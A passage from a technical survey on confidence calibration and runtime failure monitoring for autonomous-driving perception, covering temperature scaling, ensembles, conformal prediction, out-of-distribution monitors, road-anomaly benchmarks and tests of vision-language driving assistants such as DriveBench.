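| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| The same, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 |

A single temperature hardly helped this detector, but it did more for a second one that used a laser scanner, reducing the error on corrupted data from 22.5% to 15.8%. The paper's own contribution, the adjustment for familiarity, estimates how common an object's internal features were among the correctly detected objects in the training data and corrects the confidence accordingly. On corrupted data it improved every method, but treating each class of object separately made a much bigger difference. The adjustment helped more when the location changed. When the detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore,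 the adjustment reduced the error of isotonic regression from 5.1% to 3.6%.

A single temperature may not suit every part of an image. *DA-Cal* (2026) assigns a temperature to each part of the image when adapting a model from clear to bad weather. The road surface got low temperatures, while distant structures and partly hidden objects got high ones. Fitting a new temperature in new conditions is difficult because a car entering its first sleet storm has images but no labels. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection under changed conditions, points out that temperature scaling needs labelled data from the same distribution as the data in use.

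### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same data, starting from different random weights. The car runs all of them and averages their outputs. If five networks give "line present" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.78, lower than the first network's 0.98.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout randomly switches off connections or units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off once training is over. *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Melotti, Premebida and colleagues, 2022) describes leaving it on, so that the same picture gives a slightly different output on every pass. The average of several passes serves as the prediction, and their spread serves as its uncertainty.

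Both methods rely on the versions disagreeing about inputs unlike their training examples. This often happened in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, where ensembles had the lowest ECE on strongly altered pictures and five networks gave most of the benefit. But the members of an ensemble learn from the same examples and can make the same mistake, like the five networks described earlier, which were all trained only on upright lorries. The passes of a dropout network have even more in common because they use the same weights.

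Ensembles can improve calibration when conditions stay the same. In *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment*, Elallaf, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) averaged three models that estimate crash risk from satellite images, which gave an expected calibration error of 0.079, compared with 0.107 for a single model. Object detection is harder because boxes from different networks must first be matched to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried six networks and, separately, six dropout passes. Even on ordinary data, the calibration errors were 9.1% and 9.5%, compared with 8.6% without any correction. They attribute this to the merging step, which often combined neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones, into one. The ensemble also required six times the computation, and its accuracy fell.

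### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a rule with a known error rate without changing the model's confidence. In its basic form, the model gives a set of answers, such as "car or lorry", that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the share of objects that a detector misses.

To keep that share below 20%, developers take n labelled images and calculate the average fraction of objects missed at each confidence threshold. They then choose the highest threshold for which

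n/(n + 1) × (average fraction missed) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20.

The extra terms are a safety margin for the limited number of images. With 99 images, the average fraction missed must be at most 19.2%. The expected fraction missed in a new image is then at most 20% for any network, however poorly calibrated its confidence.

This guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that if they were all shuffled together, no one could tell from their statistics which one was new. Weather violates this condition because it persists. When a car drives into fog, the next several thousand frames are all foggy, and the calibration set may contain few such frames or none.

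*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), a project still in progress, tested confidence thresholds meant to miss no more than 20% of objects. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for each condition brought misses back within the limit, but at night the detector then drew between 43 and 117 boxes per image that contained no object. A driver-assistance system could hardly warn about all of those. Separate thresholds also depend on identifying the current condition, and the project's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog. No threshold can recover the 11% to 18% of objects that received no matching box even at the lowest confidence.

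Taylor and colleagues also trained a second model to estimate the probability that each box contains a real object. On pictures from the same collection as its training data, its ECE was about 0.1 percentage points. In fog pictures from another collection, boxes it gave a probability of about 9% contained a real object 17% of the time. A change of conditions can therefore make a well-calibrated model underconfident too.

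If developers know how conditions will change, they can reweight the calibration data. For example, if fog appears in 2% of the calibration images but half of the images on a journey, each foggy image gets a weight of 25 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that the weights must be correct and that the relation between an image and its correct answer must not have changed. Reweighting cannot correct for fog if the calibration set has no foggy images.

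Other methods give less precise answers in exchange for safety. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on new images using the model's own predictions as labels. This recovers part of the lost reliability, but the sets of possible answers become larger. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests a version designed for the worst case among several known environments. Its sets contained the correct answer as often as guaranteed in every environment, but they were far larger than necessary. Sets that are too large are not useful, since a lane-keeping system cannot steer by an answer that includes both "line" and "no line", even though that answer is always correct.

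A change in driving conditions does not always make a calibrated model overconfident. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated predictions of vehicles' paths on traffic slower than 5 metres per second, aiming for predicted regions that contained the true path 90% of the time. On faster traffic the regions contained it 99.8% of the time, because fast vehicles tend to drive straighter and are easier to predict. Calibrating on fast traffic and testing on slow traffic might well have put the figure below 90%.

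### The DonkeyCar experiment

If the right calibration temperature depends on conditions, a car could adjust it whenever its input looks strange. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a DonkeyCar, a small model car that steers itself by camera, on an indoor track about 20 metres long.

A network took one 64-by-64-pixel camera image and predicted the probability that the car would still be safe up to 50 frames later. The car counted as safe if it was close enough to the centre of the track, and an overhead camera measured this distance to provide the labels. The researchers recorded 25 normal drives and kept each drive whole when splitting the data, so that nearly identical frames would not end up in both the training and test sets.

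They then combined three techniques, none of which changes the trained network:

- Averaging over altered images. The network judges the original image and eight copies with slightly different contrast, colour and noise. A solid prediction barely changes, while a doubtful one moves towards 50%.
- An image score. An autoencoder that learned to compress and rebuild normal track images also tries to rebuild the current ones. The worse it does over the last 100 frames, the higher the score, from 0 for normal to 1 for very unusual.
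- A dynamics score. This compares 12 measurements with normal driving, including how jerky the steering is, how quickly the view responds to it, and how uncertain a second model is about what will happen next.

The two scores raise the temperature:

T = T₀ × exp(w₁ × image score + w₂ × dynamics score),

where T₀ is the ordinary temperature for normal driving. With T₀ = 2 and w₁ = 1, a logit of 4 gives 88% when both scores are 0, but 68% when the image score rises to 1. To find the weights, Mao and colleagues used normal data together with artificially altered data, such as images with added frost and sequences at double speed.

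They tested the method on four kinds of fault that they had kept out of this data. Two affected the image (darkness and blur), and two affected the driving (disturbed steering and throttle commands, and delayed or frozen frames). The faults occurred while the car was driving, over 37 drives and 22,253 frames. The table gives the ECE averaged across prediction horizons. The "feature distance" method, the best existing one they tried, raises the temperature when an image's internal features are far from those of known images.

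| Method | Darkness | Blur | Disturbed controls | Delay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Feature distance | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered images | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Averaging and dynamics score | 0.225 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.159 | 0.148 |
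| Averaging and image score | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| Averaging and both scores | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The full method had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.116, 37% lower than the best existing method's 0.184. About a third of that improvement came from averaging over altered images, which the existing method did not do, and the rest came from the image score. Adding the dynamics score to the image score made no significant difference (p = 0.66), even for the two faults that began in the controls.

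The image score rises when steering is disturbed, because the car soon drifts to parts of the track, and to angles, that are rare in normal driving, and the camera records unfamiliar views. Mao and colleagues had set out to test the common assumption that this score misses such faults because each frame looks normal on its own. The dynamics score also took longer, at 525 milliseconds to process one sample from scratch instead of 180. About four fifths of the extra time went on its repeated dropout passes.

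An ECE of 0.116 is still a sizeable error, and the ECE in darkness was 0.165. The method's confidence was not well calibrated in normal driving either, with an ECE of 0.121. The statistical tests compare different divisions of the calibration data on the same 37 drives. They show that the ranking of methods is stable for those drives, but another track could produce a different ranking.

### From the track to the road

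The experiment is stronger evidence than a test on edited photographs because the car had a real camera and motors, its mistakes affected what it saw next, and the correction worked on kinds of fault that were not used to fit it. This supports the idea that a system can use a measure of unfamiliarity to set how far it lowers its confidence.

Scoring images was easy, however, because normal driving was limited to one indoor track without traffic or weather. On public roads, almost every journey includes new buildings, vehicles and shadows. An autoencoder may rebuild these badly even when the lane model handles them well, and the system would then lower its confidence unnecessarily. By contrast, a worn line on an otherwise ordinary road changes few pixels, so the score might stay near 0 when the lane model is most likely to be wrong.

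The finding about the dynamics score may also depend on the car having no driver. The DonkeyCar's faults became visible because nobody corrected its course. With driver assistance, a person holding the wheel may correct a steering fault without thinking, which keeps the car in its lane and the camera's view normal. Mao and colleagues expect the dynamics score to be more useful where faults do not affect what the camera records.

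The researchers calibrated the probability that the car would stay near the centre of a track, which depends on the whole chain from camera to wheels. This is closer to what a driver wants to know than a lane model's confidence, which concerns only whether a line is there. But to calibrate it, the researchers needed an overhead camera and many frames in which the car had left the safe zone, and a carmaker cannot collect such frames on a public road by letting the car drift out of its lane.

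## How can a moving car detect that its input is unfamiliar or its output wrong?

A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs while the car is driving. On a public road, it has no overhead camera to record whether an output was right, so it must rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's own scores, its internal features, the image itself or a second sensor. The monitor reduces this evidence to one number and raises a flag when the number crosses a threshold. The car can then lower its confidence, as the DonkeyCar's software did, warn the driver or stop steering.

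Most monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is, on the assumption that models fail on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers disagree about whether monitors should measure this, and the choice affects which monitor looks best.

### Six ways to score an input

The cheapest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the model's confidence in the winning class. A monitor flags the input when

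1 − max pᵢ

exceeds a threshold. As shown earlier, softmax ignores the overall level of the class scores, so a lorry with scores of 2, 6 and 1 and a mattress with scores of −18, −14 and −19 both get 98%.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. It uses the quantity

log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₖ)),

where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The lorry gets 6.0 and the mattress −14.0, so a threshold at 0 would separate them. However, this score cannot detect ambiguity. An object with scores of 6, 6 and 1 is as likely to be a car as a lorry, yet it gets 6.7 and so appears slightly more familiar than the obvious lorry.

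The Mahalanobis distance usually works on features from inside the network. Developers run the training pictures through the network and calculate, for each class, the average feature vector μ and a covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance of a new feature vector z from the class is

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)).

If the features vary independently, the method divides each deviation by that feature's usual spread before combining them. A deviation of 1 counts as 1 if the feature usually varies by 1, but as 10 if it usually varies by 0.1. The method treats each class as a single cloud around one centre, so it can miss unfamiliar objects. If the training lorries form separate clusters of front and rear views, the centre may lie in the empty space between them, and a strange object that lands there gets a distance near zero.

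Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this problem by measuring the distance to actual training examples:

d = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest example. Searching millions of stored examples is slow, so PixOOD, one of the leading detectors of strange objects on roads, condenses them into 1,000 prototypes per class, as de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*. It divides the picture into small patches. For each patch and each class, it combines the distance to the nearest prototype with the network's score for that class, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 for how typical the patch is of the class. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest of these numbers, so a patch scores high only if no known class explains it.

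Nearest-neighbour distances can be too large for scenes that were rare in training, such as a snow-covered road, even if the model handles them well. Feature collapse also affects both kinds of distance. If the model gives a fallen ladder nearly the same features as lane lines, the ladder will be close to them under any distance measure.

Reconstruction error, the basis of the DonkeyCar's image score, does not use the driving model at all. The monitor compares the picture x with the autoencoder's rebuilt version x′ and averages the squared difference over all n pixel values:

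error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Small objects barely affect this average because they cover so little of the picture. An obstacle of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.02% of a 2048 by 1024 frame. By contrast, de Martino and colleagues note that complex or repetitive textures lead to false alarms in methods that compare a picture with its reconstruction.

A second sensor can provide a more independent check. Suppose the camera model puts the vehicle ahead at 60 metres and the radar puts it at 48. The monitor divides this gap by the error it expects from the two together:

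r = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

With typical errors of 3 metres for the camera and 0.5 metres for the radar, r is 3.9, which would rarely happen by chance. This does not show which sensor is wrong, and if both fail in the same way, there is no disagreement to detect. For lane keeping, a car's radar generally cannot confirm a lane line because it cannot detect paint. Cameras and laser scanners (lidar) detect more of the same features, and *ReinSeg* (2026) adds evidence from eight cameras to a lidar-based detector. However, a system that combines sensor readings in this way may hide a conflict between them if it does not compare them first.

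### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is closer to what a driver would experience. It is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones.

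A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR95. Suppose 90% of unfamiliar inputs score higher than every familiar one, while the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as familiar inputs. The AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detecting 95% of unfamiliar inputs requires catching half of the difficult 10%, so the threshold must be set at the median familiar score, which makes the FPR95 50%. With a camera that records 20 frames a second, the detector would raise about ten false flags a second on an ordinary road. Even a 1% rate would mean one every five seconds on average.

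Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. *ReinSeg* reports results on lidar recordings in which 87,499 of 193.9 million measured points belong to anomalous objects. A detector that flagged 1% of the normal points would raise 1.9 million false alarms, about 22 for every anomalous point. Researchers therefore also report average precision (AP), the share of flagged points that are anomalous, averaged over all detection rates.

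The false-alarm rate can also rise after release. Developers usually choose the threshold on the training data, but new data vary more, even under nominally the same conditions. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that detectors calibrated this way had 1.94 times the intended false-alarm rate, though its experiments did not involve driving. Some detectors adapt by adding familiar-looking new inputs to their stored examples of normal data, but each strange input added by mistake makes similar ones look normal too.

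### The state of road-anomaly detection

Road-anomaly benchmarks contain pictures of streets with objects missing from the usual training data, and the detector must score every pixel. SegmentMeIfYouCan, one of the main benchmarks, has one track for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and another for small obstacles on the road surface, according to *SAFe* (2026). *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) collected the results below. Each cell gives AP (higher is better), then FPR95 (lower is better), both in percent. RoadAnomaly is a separate collection from SegmentMeIfYouCan.

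| Method | Larger anomalies | Small obstacles | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 | 45.1 / 44.6 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 88.5 / 7.4 |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 | 90.2 / 7.5 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 | 87.1 / 4.8 |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 | 92.9 / 9.0 |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 96.4 / 4.3 |
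| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 94.1 / 4.0 |

Since 2022, the best false-alarm rate in the table for larger anomalies has fallen from 41% to 2%. But no method leads on every benchmark, and the differences can be very large. PixOOD has the best AP on RoadAnomaly and beats LARAD by 93.6% to 77.8% on a further benchmark of small lost objects, but it flags more than half of the normal pixels on the larger anomalies of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

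Mu and colleagues think most earlier methods respond to unfamiliar textures, so they can miss a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. To train their method, LARAD, to detect such objects, they cut ordinary background objects out of city scenes, pasted them onto the road and used more than 6,000 of these pictures. This raised the AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. LARAD still gave false alarms for a carriage and for distant mountains, neither of which resembled the training scenes. It processed about 14 pictures a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 20 a second.

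A more serious problem is that many benchmarks count false alarms only on the road and pavement, ignoring trees, buildings and sky. De Martino and colleagues tested a smaller version of PixOOD on Lost and Found, a set of 1,203 frames with small obstacles on the road. On the road area alone, the AP was 87.5% and the FPR95 was 1.8%. On the whole frame, the AP fell to 0.2% and the FPR95 rose to 70.5%. Some of the flagged objects beside the road may really have been unfamiliar, but a driver would have no use for an alarm about them.

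A car could apply the same restriction and check only the road, but it would first have to locate the road. The model that does this may fail on the same images the monitor is meant to flag, so the restriction is less reliable in the scenes where the monitor is most needed.

De Martino and colleagues also made the detector fast enough for a car. They moved its slowest calculations to the graphics processor and optimised the rest, which raised its speed from 4 to 75 frames a second on a computer of the kind used in vehicles. That speed requires pictures reduced to 640 pixels across. When they scored the whole frame on a railway benchmark with artificial obstacles, the FPR95 was 37% at this size and 30% at 1,792 pixels across.

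### Rejecting doubtful pixels on four datasets

These benchmarks test whether a detector finds strange objects. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) tested whether a monitor can make a driving model safer by rejecting some of its outputs. They used three networks that assign each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or pedestrian. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from mostly German cities. For each class, they calculated the mean and covariance of the network's outputs from up to a million correctly classified pixels. They then rejected pixels whose outputs were too far from the mean of the predicted class, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the covariance into account.

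The test measures risk, which is 1 minus the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, and coverage, which is the share of pixels the monitor keeps. As an example safety requirement, the researchers set a maximum risk of 15% and a minimum coverage of 50%. The table shows the network that did best outside Cityscapes. The AUROC in the table measures how well the distance separates correct pixels from incorrect ones.

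| Test pictures | Number | Overlap before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other cities | 500 | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 12,276 | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 41,277 | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 3,281 | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 362 | 57% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

On the German pictures most similar to the training data, rejecting a few pixels was enough. On the American and Israeli pictures, the monitor had to reject almost all pixels, and keeping half of them would have meant a risk of about 29%. The monitor was also worse at telling correct pixels from incorrect ones on these pictures, where the network made the most mistakes. For one network, stricter thresholds sometimes increased the risk because they removed correct pixels before incorrect ones.

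Besides location, the datasets differ in their cameras and labels. Some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead, and A2D2 divides certain classes more finely, which accounts for part of the apparent error. However, the monitor would probably do worse in a moving car, which would need to fix its threshold in advance. In the test, Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds over the range of distances in each picture, which they say is infeasible in a moving car.

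### Predicting failures in a simulator

A rejected pixel may not matter to the driver. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to predict when a simulated car would leave the road. A network trained to drive in sunny weather steered the car from camera pictures at about 30 mph.

ThirdEye works from attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the steering angle. In normal driving the influential pixels lie mostly along the edges of the lane. Before a failure they often spread into the background. The monitor follows these steps:

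- It makes 20 slightly noisy copies of the picture, calculates for each copy how much a small change in every pixel would alter the steering, and averages the results into one map.
- It reduces the map to a single score. The best versions used either the change from one map to the next or the error of an autoencoder that tries to rebuild the map.
- It takes the highest score within one second of driving and compares it with a threshold, which the researchers set so that 5% of normal driving would exceed it.

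The test had 71 laps and 349 failures. In 51 of the laps, the researchers added rain, snow, fog or darkness. The other 20 were sunny, but the researchers had deliberately damaged the network, for example by training it on wrong labels. The baseline was SelfOracle, a monitor that measures the reconstruction error of the camera picture.

The best version of ThirdEye predicted 99% of the failures, against 86% for SelfOracle, and it did almost as well three seconds ahead as one second ahead. The gap between the two monitors was largest for the damaged networks, where ThirdEye predicted all of the failures three seconds ahead and SelfOracle predicted 54%. This makes sense, since the pictures were normal and a monitor that examined only them had little to detect until the car was already going off course.

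However, only 44% of ThirdEye's warnings were correct, and that figure benefited from an unusually high failure rate of about five per lap. A production car fails far less often, so a much larger share of the warnings would be false. The result also doesn't show how well the monitor would work on real roads, where the background is more varied than in a simulator and may have a legitimate influence on the driving system's output.

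### A thesis supervised by Volvo

Carmakers publish little about the monitors they are developing. One exception is *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis supervised by an engineer at Volvo Cars. It also used a simulator, with an object detector trained on 32,608 street scenes. The monitor measures the straight-line distance between the features of a new picture and the centre of the training data. The monitor saves computation by taking these features from the object detector itself.

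Chen and Wang added increasing amounts of noise to the pictures and found that detection got steadily worse as the distance grew. Training pictures mostly had distances between 180 and 200, and unrelated photographs between 260 and 280, so they chose a threshold of about 240. But pictures from other simulated towns ranged from 220 to 260, so the threshold would reject some ordinary streets and accept others.

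The thesis reports that the monitor improved performance by 24.6% on noisy pictures with distances between 235 and 245. Performance here is the average overlap between detected and real objects, where 1 would be perfect, and it rose from 0.028 to 0.035. The detector was practically useless on these pictures even after the monitor removed the worst of them. The steady relation between distance and performance is a more useful result, although the thesis shows it only for two artificial kinds of noise.

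### Strange inputs or wrong outputs?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches. Unfamiliar input is only a proxy for wrong output. A monitor that detects unfamiliarity may raise an unnecessary alarm over an unusually bright picture that the model handles correctly. It may also raise no alarm when the model misclassifies a picture much like those it trained on.

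There is also no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, brightening a set of photographs cut a network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly. Whether such photographs count as unfamiliar is a matter of choice, but anyone with the right labels can check whether an output is wrong.

To test the argument, the researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every unfamiliar picture and no familiar one. They could do this because they knew which collection each picture came from. They tested two kinds of network on 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures, giving 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, had changes such as blur, or contained alterations designed to mislead the network. Even for new kinds of object, where every answer is necessarily wrong, the perfect detector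 missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made errors on familiar pictures. For the other two types, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. When the researchers compared six real monitors, the ranking depended on whether they scored them on detecting unfamiliar pictures or wrong answers.

On the road, a novelty detector could miss a much larger share of errors, because unfamiliar scenes are rarer there than in such tests. Suppose 100 of 10,000 frames are unfamiliar, and the model is wrong on all of them and on 5% of the 9,900 familiar frames, or 495. A perfect novelty detector would catch only 100 of the 595 errors, or 17%. SelfOracle had similar difficulty with the damaged driving networks, whose errors occurred on normal pictures.

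A correct output on a strange input may be luck. In thick fog, a lane model might continue the line straight ahead because most roads are straight, and it will be right until the first bend. If researchers count only wrong outputs as failures, they will score a monitor's alarm on the straight section as false, even though the model had no good evidence for its answer and the driver should have been told.

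This objection is much weaker when there is enough test data. Several hundred foggy stretches would include some bends where the model would fail, and a monitor that ignored the fog would do badly. But for rare events there may never be enough data. If a model correctly identifies an overturned lorry in all three available recordings, that is weak evidence, since a model that is right half the time would do the same one time in eight. Wrong outputs are therefore the better standard for common conditions such as rain, darkness and worn markings. For events too rare to test properly, unfamiliarity remains a reason for caution even when the few recorded outputs were correct.

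The two approaches can also help each other. Guérin and colleagues improved one novelty detector by limiting its examples of normal data to training pictures that the network had classified correctly. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, with no visible loss of precision. The improvement is small but requires no new data.

### Has the simple softmax score been beaten?

The oldest score does surprisingly well when methods are judged on how well they detect wrong outputs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from several research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples but no driving scenes. It contains ordinary test pictures, degraded pictures, new varieties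 of known classes and entirely new classes.

They ranked the methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve. To calculate it, one removes the least confident outputs one at a time, notes the error rate among those that remain, and averages these rates. If only the third most confident of four outputs is wrong, the error rates for keeping one, two, three and four outputs are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. If the least confident output were the wrong one instead, the average would be 0.06.

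The maximum softmax probability, either from a single pass or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. For one large network trained on CIFAR-10, the average error rate on degraded pictures was 1.0% with plain softmax and 1.6% with the Mahalanobis distance. On unfamiliar objects, it was 20.8% with softmax and 18.5% with the Mahalanobis distance. This suggests that a car might use softmax to detect mistakes in rain and a novelty detector to detect objects outside its known classes.

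The newer road results do not show whether this finding still holds, because road-anomaly benchmarks measure how well methods find strange objects and cannot show which score best predicts errors on familiar roads. The leading methods are far better than older ones at finding strange objects, but novelty detectors already had an advantage at that task in 2022. The softmax score is also still useful as part of a larger method. LARAD uses it to select suspicious areas for closer examination, and when Mu and colleagues replaced it with a uniform map, the FPR95 on RoadAnomaly rose from 4.0% to 5.6%.

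The score is less useful when a computer stores it with limited precision, because very high confidences round to exactly 1 and cannot be ranked. When Jaeger and colleagues stored the class scores of the large CIFAR-10 network with 64 bits each, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.95. With the usual 32 bits it was 0.86, and with 16 bits it was 0.69. In-car computers often use 16 bits for speed, as the fastest version of PixOOD does. Temperature scaling reduces the problem.

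Softmax also cannot help when a network outputs only a steering angle, because there are no class probabilities, or when a detector misses an object, because a missed object has no confidence score. *TRIM* (2026) addresses missed objects by monitoring activity inside a lidar-based detector over several frames. On city driving recordings, its monitor predicted current and imminent misses better than a similar one that used one frame at a time.

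Another recent monitor, *EvoEye* (2026), predicts collisions from signals throughout a driverless system, including how its components interact. With a target false-alarm rate of 5% of frames, it caught 15 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best alternative in simulated highway scenarios and 24 points more in city scenarios. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean an average of one false alarm every second, so a car would have to combine many frames before warning the driver.

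## Do language-model driving assistants know when their advice is unreliable?

A vision-language model can reply that the fog is too thick to tell, whereas a classifier must choose one of the classes it learned. But in tests on driving questions, current models often answer even when the pictures do not contain the evidence they need. Extra training has greatly reduced these unsupported answers in at least two small models.

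### From camera images to words

The model cuts each camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, in the same format it uses for words. The image and the driver's question then form one sequence. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, and adds the chosen token to the sequence.

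Each new word therefore depends on the picture, the question and the words already written, but the procedure does not set how much weight the picture gets. After "In fog, drivers should", the model is likely to write "slow" regardless of what the camera shows, because that phrase is so common in its training text.

Some driving models produce an explanation along with a planned path. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether the explanation affects the path by inserting explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had the camera images or the car's recent motion. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tested four such models and also found only a weak link between the stated reasons and the driving. An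 explanation such as "slowing down for the cyclist" may therefore describe the scene accurately but not why the car slowed down.

### Three ways to read its confidence

Developers can calculate a confidence from the token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If every token has a probability of 95%, a 5-token answer has an overall probability of 77%, and a 20-token answer 36%, although the longer answer may be just as reliable. Averaging over the tokens removes most of the effect of length.

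A more serious problem arises when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how well each kind of confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. On mathematical questions about pictures, a model that answered directly was right 64% of the time, and its token probabilities scored 0.43. A version trained to reason was right 80% of the time, but its token probabilities scored 0.01. The reasoning already contains the answer before the model gives it, so the answer is easy to predict whether or not it is correct. On a different set of questions, hiding every mention of the answer in the reasoning raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48.

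One can also ask the model how sure it is. Its answer, such as "90%" or "9 out of 10", is text generated by the same process as its advice. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and tested whether the ratings reflected their reasoning. One model expressed doubt, with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck", in 22.5% of its written reasoning. In 78.5% of the cases tested, its confidence changed by no more than 2 percentage points from just before the doubt to just after. Hiding all of the reasoning raised its confidence slightly. The other model had been trained specifically to improve its calibration, yet its rating was even less sensitive to changes in its description of the picture. A model can achieve good average calibration by learning how often it is right on each type of question, much like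 the earlier lane model that gave 0.8 for every frame.

Agreement between repeated answers needs no access to the model's internal numbers. Developers ask the same question K times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and calculate

agreement = (answers that match the most common one) / K.

If a model answers the same question ten times and seven of the answers are "stop", the agreement is 0.7. Welch and colleagues found this the most dependable of the measures for models that reason. It scored 0.77 for the reasoning model on the mathematical questions, but only 0.22 when that model had to recognise pet breeds. Agreement also misleads when a model is biased towards one answer, because its ten answers will match even if they are wrong. Producing ten answers instead of one is also a burden for a computer in a moving car.

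None of these experiments used road scenes, so the exact figures may not apply to driving.

### DriveBench and the black images

Removing the image is the clearest way to test whether a model's answer depends on it. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this with DriveBench, a test of 12 models with 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions. The questions cover what nearby objects are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do and how it will move. Each model received clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption (including fog, a blocked lens and a failed camera), and completely black images.

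With clean images, people correctly answered 93.3% of the three-option questions about nearby objects. The table shows the models that did better than guessing.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
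| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

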